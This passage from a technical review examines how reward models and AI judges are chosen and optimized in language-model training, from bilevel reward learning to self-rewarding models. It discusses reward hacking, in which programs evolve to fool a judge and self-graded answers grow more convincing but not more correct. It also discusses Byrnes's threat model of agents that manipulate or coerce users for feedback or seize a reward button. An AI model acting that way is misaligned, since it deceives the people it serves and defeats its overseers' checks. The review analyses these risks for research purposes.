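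Eureka is now one example of a much larger field. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods that change rewards during training. One family relies on large pretrained models, and another uses an inner and an outer loop.

### When two levels become one

All these methods train the policy on the learned reward, but a powerful enough outer loop optimizes the policy for the outer objective as strongly as training on that objective directly would.

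Let $J(\pi)$ be the outer objective's score for a policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_r$ be the policy that the inner loop produces from the reward function $r$. The outer loop looks for the reward function with the highest $J(\pi_r)$. Since $\pi_r$ is always a policy, this can't be higher than the best score of any policy. Now suppose that for every policy there is a learnable reward function that makes the inner loop produce it. Some reward function then produces the policy that scores best on $J$, so

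$$\max_r J(\pi_r) = \max_\pi J(\pi)$$

Searching over reward functions therefore has the same optimum as training the policy directly on the outer objective. The second-order proxy then acts as a first-order one, and the learned reward is only an intermediate step.

It isn't quite enough for every policy to be optimal for some reward function. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, and the inner loop could produce any of them. Each policy needs a reward function for which it is the *only* optimum. Such reward functions exist for chatbots. Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus $c$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$. The only optimum then gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/c}$. To get a particular policy $\pi$, the team can set

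$$r(y) = c \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Substituting this into the formula gives back $\pi$. So the right reward function can produce, or approximate as closely as the team likes, any policy that gives only answers the starting model could already give.

In Wahi's example of five possible outputs, proxy A gives output c a score of 0.80 and output e a score of 1.00, but their true qualities are 0.90 and 0.10. Suppose the team uses proxy A as its outer objective. If it has only two reward functions to choose from, one that trains the system to produce b and one that trains it to produce c, it will correctly choose the second. If it can learn any reward function, it will end up with one that trains the system to produce e.

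The collapse happens only if the outer objective measures what the trained policy does. The chatbot team's agreement rate doesn't, because it compares a reward model with labels on existing answers. Tuning a reward model against those 500 labels would overfit them, but it wouldn't directly favour chatbots that exploit the labellers' weaknesses. However, the agreement rate may be a poor predictor of how good a chatbot the reward model will train. A criterion based on the trained chatbot's behaviour is more relevant, but a strong outer loop will optimize the chatbot against it.

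Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, worked through a case in which the collapse is visible in the algebra. Their outer objective is how well a model fits a dataset, and the inner loop trains the model on a reward plus $\lambda$ times the randomness (entropy) of its outputs. The reward is $-u$ times the squared distance between the model's output and the real data. If the data are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the best choice is

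$$u = \frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}$$

For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, $u$ is 1/8, and the inner loop produces outputs with a variance of exactly 4. Benechehab and colleagues proved that with this reward the inner loop minimizes a KL divergence between the model and the data distribution, so it reaches the same result as direct fitting. In a test on synthetic data, training with the learned reward fit the data as well as direct training did, and the model's mean and variance converged faster.

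This also explains how the collapse fits with the bird's results. The bird gained from a different reward because it couldn't optimize the designer's objective directly, but this limitation also protected the designer from mistakes in that objective. If worms are the wrong thing to count, a bird that eats two in 200,000 steps can do little harm, but the learned reward makes it thousands of times better at eating them.

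### What keeps the levels apart in practice

Most real systems stop well short of a full collapse, partly because their reward functions can't express every policy. The bird's reward had two weights, and only their ratio mattered, so the outer loop could adjust just one number. Choosing among 3,240 reward functions for the thirsty animal took less than 12 bits of information. A neural network that scores whole answers is much less restricted.

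A designer can also restrict the reward. In *potential-based shaping*, which Bahrpeyma reviews, the learner gets its original reward plus a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ whenever it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any fixed function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. Over a whole path, the bonuses cancel except at the ends, so they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. This restriction protects the learner only if the original reward is sound. The classical guarantee also assumes that $\Phi$ stays fixed, but many current methods change it during training. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the speed of these changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

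An outer loop may also take few steps, which limits the optimization pressure on the outer objective. One Eureka search trained about 80 policies. Because later reward functions built on earlier ones, the search probably put somewhat more pressure on its fitness function than keeping the best of 80 would, but that pressure was still modest compared with the millions of gradient steps in a large training run. The method of Zheng and colleagues updates the reward after every policy update, so it lacks this protection.

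Using one reward function for many tasks also keeps it from fitting the details of any single task. Food and water were in different places in each of the thirsty animal's environments, and the reward depended only on hunger and thirst. The reward could not encode a route to the food, so it had to capture something true in every environment, namely that thirst gets in the way of eating. But if the outer objective has the same flaw in every task, such as favouring long answers, a reward function that exploits the flaw will score well in all of them.

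### Why the learner cannot set its own objective

Even if two levels can collapse into one, the learner still needs a fixed outer objective. Suppose it chose its own reward function instead, with rewards of at most 1, and looked for the policy and reward function that together give the highest total. It could set the reward to 1 for everything. Every policy would then get the maximum, and the reward would no longer favour any behaviour over another. A fixed outer objective prevents this because it scores what the policy does and gives no credit for setting the rewards high.

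Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, discusses this problem for agents that choose their own goals, as people do. Gershman asks what would stop such an agent from entering "perpetual bliss where every state is infinitely rewarding", and suggests that fitness prevents this in living things. An animal that enjoys falling off cliffs will not survive long. Fitness acts as an outer objective that the animal can't rewrite.

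Gershman also proposes a measure inside the agent that is harder to fool, called *expected prediction error*. For a given goal, it is

$$U = V - \hat V$$

where $V$ is the total discounted reward that the agent would actually get by pursuing the goal and $\hat V$ is what it currently expects to get. Suppose the agent makes every state worth 1 and discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. Then $V$ is 10. Once the agent has learned to expect 10, $U$ falls to zero, so there is nothing more to gain from self-deception. The agent does better by choosing a goal that it doesn't yet know how to reach.

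Choosing goals by expected prediction error is an improvement on maximizing a self-chosen reward, but it still requires something fixed. If an agent could keep raising its rewards, from 1 to 2 to 3, they would keep exceeding its expectations. Gershman's model prevents this because the designer fixes the reward at 1 in a single goal state and 0 everywhere else. Expected prediction error also favours goals that are new and achievable, whether or not anyone wants the agent to achieve them. This may help an agent keep learning, which is Gershman's purpose, but a developer who wants a helpful chatbot would still need an objective that refers to helpfulness.

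### A bandit that picks the reward model for each batch

LASeR, a method for training language models, makes the outer choice from a short list while training is under way. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, used a *multi-armed bandit*, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the payoffs which ones are worth picking again. The options were four reward models that had done well on a public leaderboard. For each batch of prompts, the method works as follows:

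1. The bandit looks at a numerical summary of the prompts and picks the reward model with the highest predicted payoff, plus an allowance for uncertainty so that it also tries less familiar ones.
2. The language model writes 30 answers to each prompt, and the chosen reward model scores them.
3. The program turns the scores into pairs of better and worse answers and trains the language model to prefer the better ones.
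4. The bandit receives its payoff, which is the negative of the training loss on that batch.

So the bandit gets no human labels and no correct answers. Its feedback depends on how well the language model has learned the preferences of the reward model that the bandit itself picked. For each pair, the main part of the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(b\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $b$ is a constant, and $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers since the previous round of training. The loss is low if the language model has moved firmly towards the answers that the reward model prefers, and it doesn't depend on whether those answers are better.

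At the start of a round, both changes are zero, so swapping the preferred and rejected answers in every pair would reverse the direction of the first small update, but the loss would still fall by the same amount. On this part of the loss, a reward model that is always wrong would at first get the same score as one that is always right. A reward model that just ranks longer answers higher might score better than either, because its rankings are easy to learn.

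Nguyen and colleagues argue that a low loss shows that a reward model gives informative and consistent rankings. They add that the language model can distinguish good answers from bad ones to some extent before this training begins. For reasoning tasks, they also included a term that favours reward models whose preferred answers already have a high probability under the language model. If the language model is fairly competent, such answers are more often correct, so the payoff on these tasks has some connection with quality.

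The results suggest that the connection was useful. On three reasoning benchmarks with known correct answers, LASeR reached an average accuracy of 76.3%. Picking a reward model at random for each batch gave 74.7%, using only the leaderboard's best one gave 74.9%, and averaging the scores of all four gave 73.7%. The bandit wasn't given the correct answers, so these gains can't come from optimizing for them. On open-ended requests, GPT-4o judged answers from LASeR's model better than those from the model trained with the leaderboard's best reward model 56% of the time, but GPT-4o could share some of the reward models' preferences.

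All four reward models were reasonably good, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that performance may suffer if the choice is limited to weak or biased models. The payoff would be a poor outer objective for a search over all possible reward functions, because the search would select whichever preference is easiest to learn, which could be a preference for bullet points.

### User feedback as the outer objective

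In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose an outer objective that comes from the people a system serves. They argue that if human raters judge a system's answers before anyone has acted on them, the system can't discover strategies better than those the raters recognize. They want rewards to come instead from consequences, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a user's report that a cake tasted good.

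The user's goal would determine which consequences count. If a user asks for help getting fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked into one reward. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then fine-tune the network, which could correct a bad combination. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and signals from the environment below it. A small amount of feedback could then guide a large amount of learning. In a footnote, they add that the feedback can also be viewed as a single reward that forms the agent's overall objective, which is the collapse described above.

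Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that Silver and Sutton's plan would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If the reward includes human feedback, the agent can gain by forcing or manipulating people into giving better feedback. Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to reply that their two-level design is more sophisticated than these examples. But if every reward the network can express leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, choosing among them flexibly doesn't help.

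Together, these objections apply to both restricted and unrestricted reward functions. If the network can express almost any reward, the system is in effect optimizing user feedback, which it can raise by influencing the user. There may be no safe reward available if the network can combine only a few signals.

The outer loop can favour manipulation even if the agent doesn't plan it. Suppose an AI fitness coach trains partly on how long users talk to it, and flattery makes them both talk longer and report more satisfaction. The outer loop will then give conversation time more weight, even though the coach never trains on satisfaction. The GPT-4o update may have been a mild case of user feedback strengthening flattery in this way. An agent that plans ahead has a further reason to interfere with feedback, because the feedback could change the reward it is pursuing.

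Silver has suggested that feedback could make such systems safer. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, he says that a system whose overall goal is human well-being would change course once its paperclip production began to distress people. This is a fair point about mistakes that people notice while they can still respond, but it doesn't cover an agent that can suppress the signs of distress more easily than it can remove the cause.

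A commenter on the essay argued that human feedback would fix the paint-shaker and forced-exercise problems, because while the agent's values are forming, it will be too weak to coerce anyone without getting negative feedback. The commenter thought the agent would more likely learn a complicated proxy for reward that would lead it badly astray in unfamiliar situations. The commenter suggested, as a better example of an agent exploiting its reward, one that produces what people *think* is good, such as a convincing safety proposal that it doesn't expect to work. Byrnes replied that a powerful learner keeps exploring, just as a chess program that learns early that losing its queen is bad can still discover when to sacrifice it. This reply depends on the agent learning throughout its life, as Silver and Sutton's would, so it is weaker for a system whose training ends before it can coerce anyone.

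Another commenter suggested that developers might have to fix reward design before they could build very capable agents, because agents that exploit their rewards write papers and code that look good but don't work. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. A user tells an agent to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only after the money has been in the bank for a while and the user has checked how it got there. The agent can't earn this reward with work that merely looks good, so it could become very capable and profitable without anyone solving the deeper problem of reward design. This would work until the agent could seize the button.

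The commenter objected that human checking would remove most of the value of automation, but Byrnes pointed out that the user checks only the final result. His reply seems right for outcomes that users can recognize, such as money in the bank or an umbrella that keeps them dry. A delayed check of a result is also harder to influence with flattery than a satisfaction rating. But Byrnes doesn't think the button would work for AI alignment research, because experts in that field have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound. An agent trained on their approval would learn to convince them, and waiting longer before pressing the button would not necessarily show whether the agent was right.

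## Choosing reward models and AI judges automatically

Few development teams can wait for real-world results before every choice, as the user with the reward button does. A team with dozens of reward models or judges to compare usually automates the choice:

1. People compare or grade a sample of existing answers.
2. Every candidate scores the same answers. A candidate may be a reward model, or a language model with a particular set of grading instructions.
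3. The team keeps the candidate that agrees best with the people.
4. The team uses the winner to pick new answers or to train a system.

Steps 1 to 3 test how well each candidate measures existing answers. In step 4, the team optimizes against the winner by searching for answers that it scores highly. A judge that is right about typical answers may be wrong about the ones it scores highest, which is the same risk the chatbot team took with reward model C.

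### A judge that can tell easy questions from hard ones

Some measures of agreement don't even test whether a judge can choose between two answers. Suppose a judge grades two answers to each of three questions on a ten-point scale:

| Question | Answer 1: true quality | Answer 1: judge's score | Answer 2: true quality | Answer 2: judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
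| Hard | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Over all six answers, the judge's scores correlate at 0.92 with true quality. Yet for every question, the judge scores the worse answer higher, so a team would do better choosing at random. The correlation is high because easy questions get good answers and the judge gives those answers high scores, but that doesn't help a team choose between two answers to the same question.

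Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Landesberg measured the judge's usefulness by its *recovery*:

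$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

The judge's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picks.

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation is therefore

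$$r = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\; r_{\text{within}} \approx 0.77\, r_{\text{between}} + 0.22\, r_{\text{within}}$$

The judge's ability to compare answers to the same prompt contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. A judge with no such ability could still reach 0.41, and one with perfect ability would reach only 0.63.

Ties were part of the problem. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so about two-thirds of the pairs tied. When Landesberg instead asked the judge which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

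The chatbot team's agreement rate avoids the main problem because each of its 500 comparisons is between two answers to the same question. It could still overstate the judge's ability if many of the pairs include an obviously bad answer. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the data, the share of untied pairs that the judge ordered correctly rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, and the overall correlation rose to 0.82, even though the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

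### Whether a benchmark score predicts the trained policy

A team can also skip the labelling and choose the reward model that scores highest on a public benchmark. In 2024 the standard one was RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known preferred answers. Wen and colleagues had found that accuracy was a better guide to best-of-n sampling than to reinforcement learning, and they used RewardBench's prompts to test which comparisons best predict the results of each. Comparisons between middling and poor answers were the most predictive for best-of-n sampling, while those between top and middling answers were the most predictive for reinforcement learning, probably because training pushes a policy further towards the top. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the leading reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after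 training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built mostly from new prompts, in which a reward model usually has to find the one good answer among four. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with how well each model picked the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions.

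For reinforcement learning, the score was much less useful. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. The score identified the weakest ones, but models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers barely improved the policy because they had been built from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to copy the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model.

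### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, gave a reason why accuracy can fail to predict training results. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are.

Suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time and a mediocre one half the time, and almost never writes gibberish. One reward model is perfectly accurate. It gives the good answer 0.51, the mediocre one 0.50 and all kinds of gibberish lower scores, in the right order. Another gives the good answer 1.0 and the mediocre one 0.5, but ranks the gibberish wrongly. The less accurate model initially pushes the policy towards the good answer 50 times as hard, because the initial push is proportional to the gap between the rewards it gives the two common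 answers.

Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity *reward variance*, which is the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy actually gives to a prompt. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result also implies that different policies need different reward models, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers but nearly equal scores to another's.

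To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, all adjusted to the same overall scale. One was a gold reward model with its ranking intact but the gaps between its scores compressed. This perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. The gain in gold score after one pass through the training prompts had these correlations with measurements made before training:

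| Measured before training | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Average of reward variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

These figures come from only a handful of reward models. The negative ones are partly due to including the compressed model, and Razin and colleagues say that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with the gain. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because overoptimization sets in sooner with an inaccurate reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the size of the gaps makes no difference, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

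Ties cause the same problem in training. In one widely used method, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt and learns from how their scores differ. If all the scores are equal, it learns nothing from that prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge gives equal scores within a group, as well as its accuracy.

### Newer results from 2026

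Most newer evidence also suggests that a general benchmark is a weak guide to how well a reward model will work in training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much a reward model improved the policy. Accuracy on examples from the training prompts was a much better predictor. A team that plans to train on customer questions should therefore test its reward models on customer questions.

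*R-Align* (2026) found that judges' accuracy on one benchmark correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the policies trained with them. A stricter score that also takes the judge's reasoning into account correlated at 0.95. But the judges' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much. The result shows that accuracy didn't help to choose between judges of similar quality, as teams often must, but it might still separate good judges from bad ones.

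Which judge is better may also depend on when training stops. In story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge reached a peak rating of 803, then fell to 501. At that point, a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the judge was rated 542. A team would therefore choose the trained judge if it compared peak ratings, but the off-the-shelf judge if it compared ratings at the end.

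### When the standard of truth is another model

Many of these studies, including those by Wen and colleagues, Razin and colleagues, and Raychev and colleagues, as well as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, follow Gao and colleagues in using a gold reward model in place of people. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a single "gold-standard judge" provides both the labels for training the other judges and the standard for evaluating the resulting policies. So studies of whether a selection criterion can be trusted rely on another proxy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticizes on similar grounds studies that check reward models against general-purpose AI judges or unrelated question sets.

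It can be unclear whether a reward model is reliable enough to serve as such a standard. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score in Malik and colleagues' results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* used it as an alternative gold model, treating its scores as the truth, to check that the paper's findings did not depend on the original gold model. But when *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used its scores to label training data, the resulting language models got significantly worse, so the researchers switched to a judge that scored lower on RewardBench 2. They give no figures for these early experiments, and the fault may lie in how they used the scores.

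Gold models are enough to show that accuracy *can* fail as a criterion, because it fails even when researchers know the "truth" exactly. They are less reliable for finding which criterion would work with people, whose preferences are less consistent than a model's and have different biases. Malik and colleagues rely less on gold models to stand in for people, since most of their tasks have answers that a program can check. Those tasks, however, show little about whether a reward model can judge tone or tact.

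### Tuning a judge on 20 examples

Developers can improve a judge by changing its grading instructions, without retraining it, and software can make these changes automatically. The main difficulty is that expert grades are scarce.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) describes a judge built for ChatInvent, an AI assistant at the drug company AstraZeneca. Five experts graded the assistant's answers to 30 questions for completeness, relevance, clear structure and staying within scope, using scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Granqvist and colleagues compared four language models' grades with the experts' majority vote and chose Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. An optimizer then added graded examples from 20 of the questions to the judge's instructions. On the other 10 questions, average agreement with the experts rose from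 0.80 to 0.86.

Ten questions with four grades each make 40 grades, so the improvement is five half-point steps in total. If five grades had changed, and each was equally likely to get better or worse, all five would have improved by chance 3% of the time. If seven had improved and two had got worse, the net gain would be the same, but an imbalance at least that large would occur by chance 9% of the time. Grades for the same answer are also related, which makes the evidence weaker. The team had also used all 30 questions to choose the language model, so the 10 test questions were not completely fresh.

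The experts' grades were themselves uncertain. Agreement among the experts was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for the other three qualities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The judge was still useful for finding faults. On 70 further questions, it showed that the assistant often ran the right tools but left the results out of its answer, which the developers could confirm by looking. Granqvist and colleagues also suggest a more demanding use, in which the assistant would keep working until the judge scored its answer high enough for completeness. The judge's score would then become the assistant's target, and agreement on 10 questions is very little evidence that the score would remain reliable when used that way.

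Samples can be larger where labels already exist. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tuned judges on 500 cases from RewardBench 2 and tested them on the remaining 1,263. A 6-point rise in accuracy on those test cases would mean about 76 more correct choices.

### Doing without labels, or choosing which to collect

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, removed human labels from the search altogether. Their method looks for the best instructions to give a language model for a task, such as following a chain of logical statements. It works like a tournament:

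1. The program picks two sets of instructions, favouring those that seem strong and whose relative strength is still uncertain.
2. The language model answers the same questions under each set, and a judge picks the better answers.
3. The program updates its record of wins and losses.
4. From time to time, the language model writes variations on the current leader, which join the tournament.

At the end, the program keeps the instructions that beat the most rivals. On 13 of 16 reasoning tasks, these instructions were more accurate than those from the other label-free methods Wu and colleagues tried.

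The results depended on how good the judge was at the task. When two answers differed, the judge chose the correct one 89% of the time on a task about tracking objects, but only 59% of the time on one about geometric shapes. On the geometry task, the winning instructions were 11.4 points less accurate than those chosen with the help of labels. A stronger judge raised the rate of correct choices on that task from 59% to 87%.

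For open-ended questions, the same Llama model guided the search and graded the result, so its biases might have inflated the grades. Wu and colleagues had four models from other families re-grade a sample of the outputs against reference answers. All four scored the new method above its main rival, by 0.09 to 0.20 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.18 for the original judge. A bias peculiar to Llama is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though a bias shared by all the models could. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method optimizes for whatever the judge scores highly, which may include style.

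If a team can collect a few labels, it can try to choose the most informative items to label. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Metric Match* by having several AI models besides the judge score every item. They draw 20 random subsets and keep the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole collection. People then label only that subset.

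The method reduced the average error in estimating a judge's agreement with people by 18.7% compared with labelling a random subset, and it needed about a third fewer labels for the same accuracy. But it gave the better estimate in only 54% of trials, so a team that uses it once shouldn't expect a noticeable benefit. It also assumes that a subset typical of agreement among AI models is typical of agreement between AI and people. Where this didn't hold, the method could do worse than random selection. It estimates how reliable one judge is, and Unell and colleagues leave open how to choose the best of several.

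### What the judge can see and what it can solve

Comparing judges can distract a team from the simpler improvement of giving the judge the right information. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. On one collection of factual claims, the judges had balanced accuracies (where 50% is chance) of 57% to 59% when they saw only the text to be checked. When they also saw the source document, they scored 78% to 80%.

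When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. A system simply told to revise its answers reached 87%.

A search can find a weakness even in a well-informed judge. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested a judge from a widely used software package, set up as its documentation recommends and running on Claude Opus 4.8. Another Claude model wrote eight short programs in each of 12 rounds. After each round, the search kept the best two programs as a starting point for the next. Half of a program's score came from the judge and half from tests that the search could see. Gozel also ran hidden tests that did not influence the search.

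One task was to merge overlapping or touching ranges of numbers. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs got a high score but failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged ranges that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge's explanation quoted the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for full marks.

Gozel then tried a defence called *commit-first judging*, in which the judge solves the task before seeing any candidate and accepts only candidates that match its solution. On the merging task, this left no high-scoring failures in either run. On a second task, reading durations written as text, the number of high-scoring failures rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution accepted badly formed input. One run ended with programs that reproduced the judge's mistake and passed two-thirds of the hidden tests, exactly the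 same share as the judge's solution.

A small test of each judge's ability to solve the tasks could have predicted this. Gozel had each judge try each task three times. Opus never solved the duration task and solved the merging task only once, so the perfect result on that task may have involved some luck. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the merging task all three times. As a judge without the defence, it let through only 4 high-scoring failures out of 96. A team that chose its judge by general ability would have picked Opus, which was far easier to exploit.

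The experiment covered only four small tasks, and on two of them the programs were correct from the start, leaving nothing to exploit. But the conditions were ordinary. Gozel also examined the default judges in eight popular software frameworks, and none of the 24 that could have used the defence did.

### Matching the criterion to the use

Overall agreement can be a reasonable criterion for choosing a judge to rank whole systems, because the judge's random errors average out. A judge with only a 55% chance of preferring the better system's answer to each prompt will favour that system overall about 99.9% of the time across 1,000 prompts. The judge's errors must not systematically favour either system, so the team should check for biases towards features such as length or a familiar style.

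The same judge would be nearly useless for picking one of two answers to a single prompt. To test a judge for that task, the team should measure recovery, using several answers from the system it will deploy. In a small trial by Landesberg with 24 prompts and fresh answers from one model, the judge had an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%. If the team plans to choose from many answers, it should also have people label those the judge scores highest, since it will use those answers.

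To choose a reward model or AI judge for training, the team needs to check that it scores the policy's own answers to the training prompts accurately, and that the scores vary enough for the policy to learn from them. These checks don't show what will happen once the policy has changed, so the team also needs a trial run with the intended training method and length. The team should then have people evaluate the trained policy, or use tests that played no part in the reward. If the team runs many trials and keeps the best, that evaluation becomes an outer objective and needs a fresh check.

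## Judges trained or replaced by other judges

Human checks are expensive, and frequent retraining requires many of them. Some researchers therefore use AI models to improve the judge as well as the system it grades.

### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both chatbot and judge. They trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the gradings, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. Each later round went like this:

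1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The chatbot writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same chatbot, now acting as judge, grades each answer out of five. It does this three times and averages the grades.
4. Training makes the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.

The updated model then both writes and judges answers in the next round. With GPT-4 as the judge, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.9% before the first round, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. The model's rankings of answers also moved closer to people's rankings. It didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off.

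A simplified case shows why they might. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model $\pi_t$. If training also penalizes KL divergence from $\pi_t$ with weight $c$, the formula for KL-penalized training gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y)/c} = \pi_t(y)^{1+1/c}$$

With $c = 1$, each round squares the odds between any two answers. If the model starts out giving the right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%, the right answer rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, leaving little room for further gains. If the wrong answer starts at 60%, it rises in the same way, because training strengthens whichever answer was already more likely.

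A model that grades answers in writing can do better than this, because it may recognize a good answer more reliably than it produces one. That advantage also disappears once the judge gives nearly all answers the same grade. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, attributes the slowdown to the judge. Self-rewarding trains the model to answer, so its judging improves only as a side effect. A judge that stops improving gives less useful feedback and becomes easier to exploit.

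### Grading the gradings

Meta-Rewarding, a method from 2024, therefore trains the judge too. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, describe how one model plays three roles:

| Role | What the model does | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Answers prompts | Answers that the judge scores highly |
| Judge | Grades each answer several times | Gradings that the meta-judge prefers |
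| Meta-judge | Compares two gradings of the same answer | Nothing directly |

The meta-judge receives the prompt, the answer, the grading instructions and two gradings that disagree. It compares the gradings in both orders, since models often favour whichever comes first. The program converts the meta-judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players, and trains the judge to prefer the highest-rated grading over the lowest-rated. The researchers also had to correct the meta-judge's preference for longer gradings.

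Meta-Rewarding raised the model's win rate from 22.9% to 39.4% on one benchmark and from 20.6% to 29.1% on another, but AI judges scored both benchmarks. No part of the training checks whether the meta-judge is right. If the model is biased toward confident answers, it will write them, grade them highly and approve those grades. A fourth role for the same model would have the same weakness. Ma and colleagues, whose work Silva and colleagues review, found that meta-judges handled bias about as well as single judges, with a modest improvement in position bias.

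### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Mathematics is a good test of self-grading because the answers are easy to check. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly at it and proposes grading each step of a solution. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a model grades only whole answers.

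In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school problems per round. The same model accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the correct one, and training made accepted answers more likely than rejected ones. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning when it wrote answers, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, a program checked the model's answers to 1,319 other problems against the correct answers, which were not used in training.

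The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The difference between these two rates is

$$\text{gap} = (\text{share wrong} \times \text{rate of accepting wrong answers}) - (\text{share right} \times \text{rate of rejecting right answers})$$

The gap reached 0.74. It can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which was 0.79 before training. When the model could reason before answering, it got 84% right and the gap was only 0.09. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, so the small gap doesn't mean it had become reliable.

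In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap hardly changed, so the cause was the judge's reward rather than the training method. But with a Gemma model in both roles, the judge's acceptance rate rose in only three of five runs.

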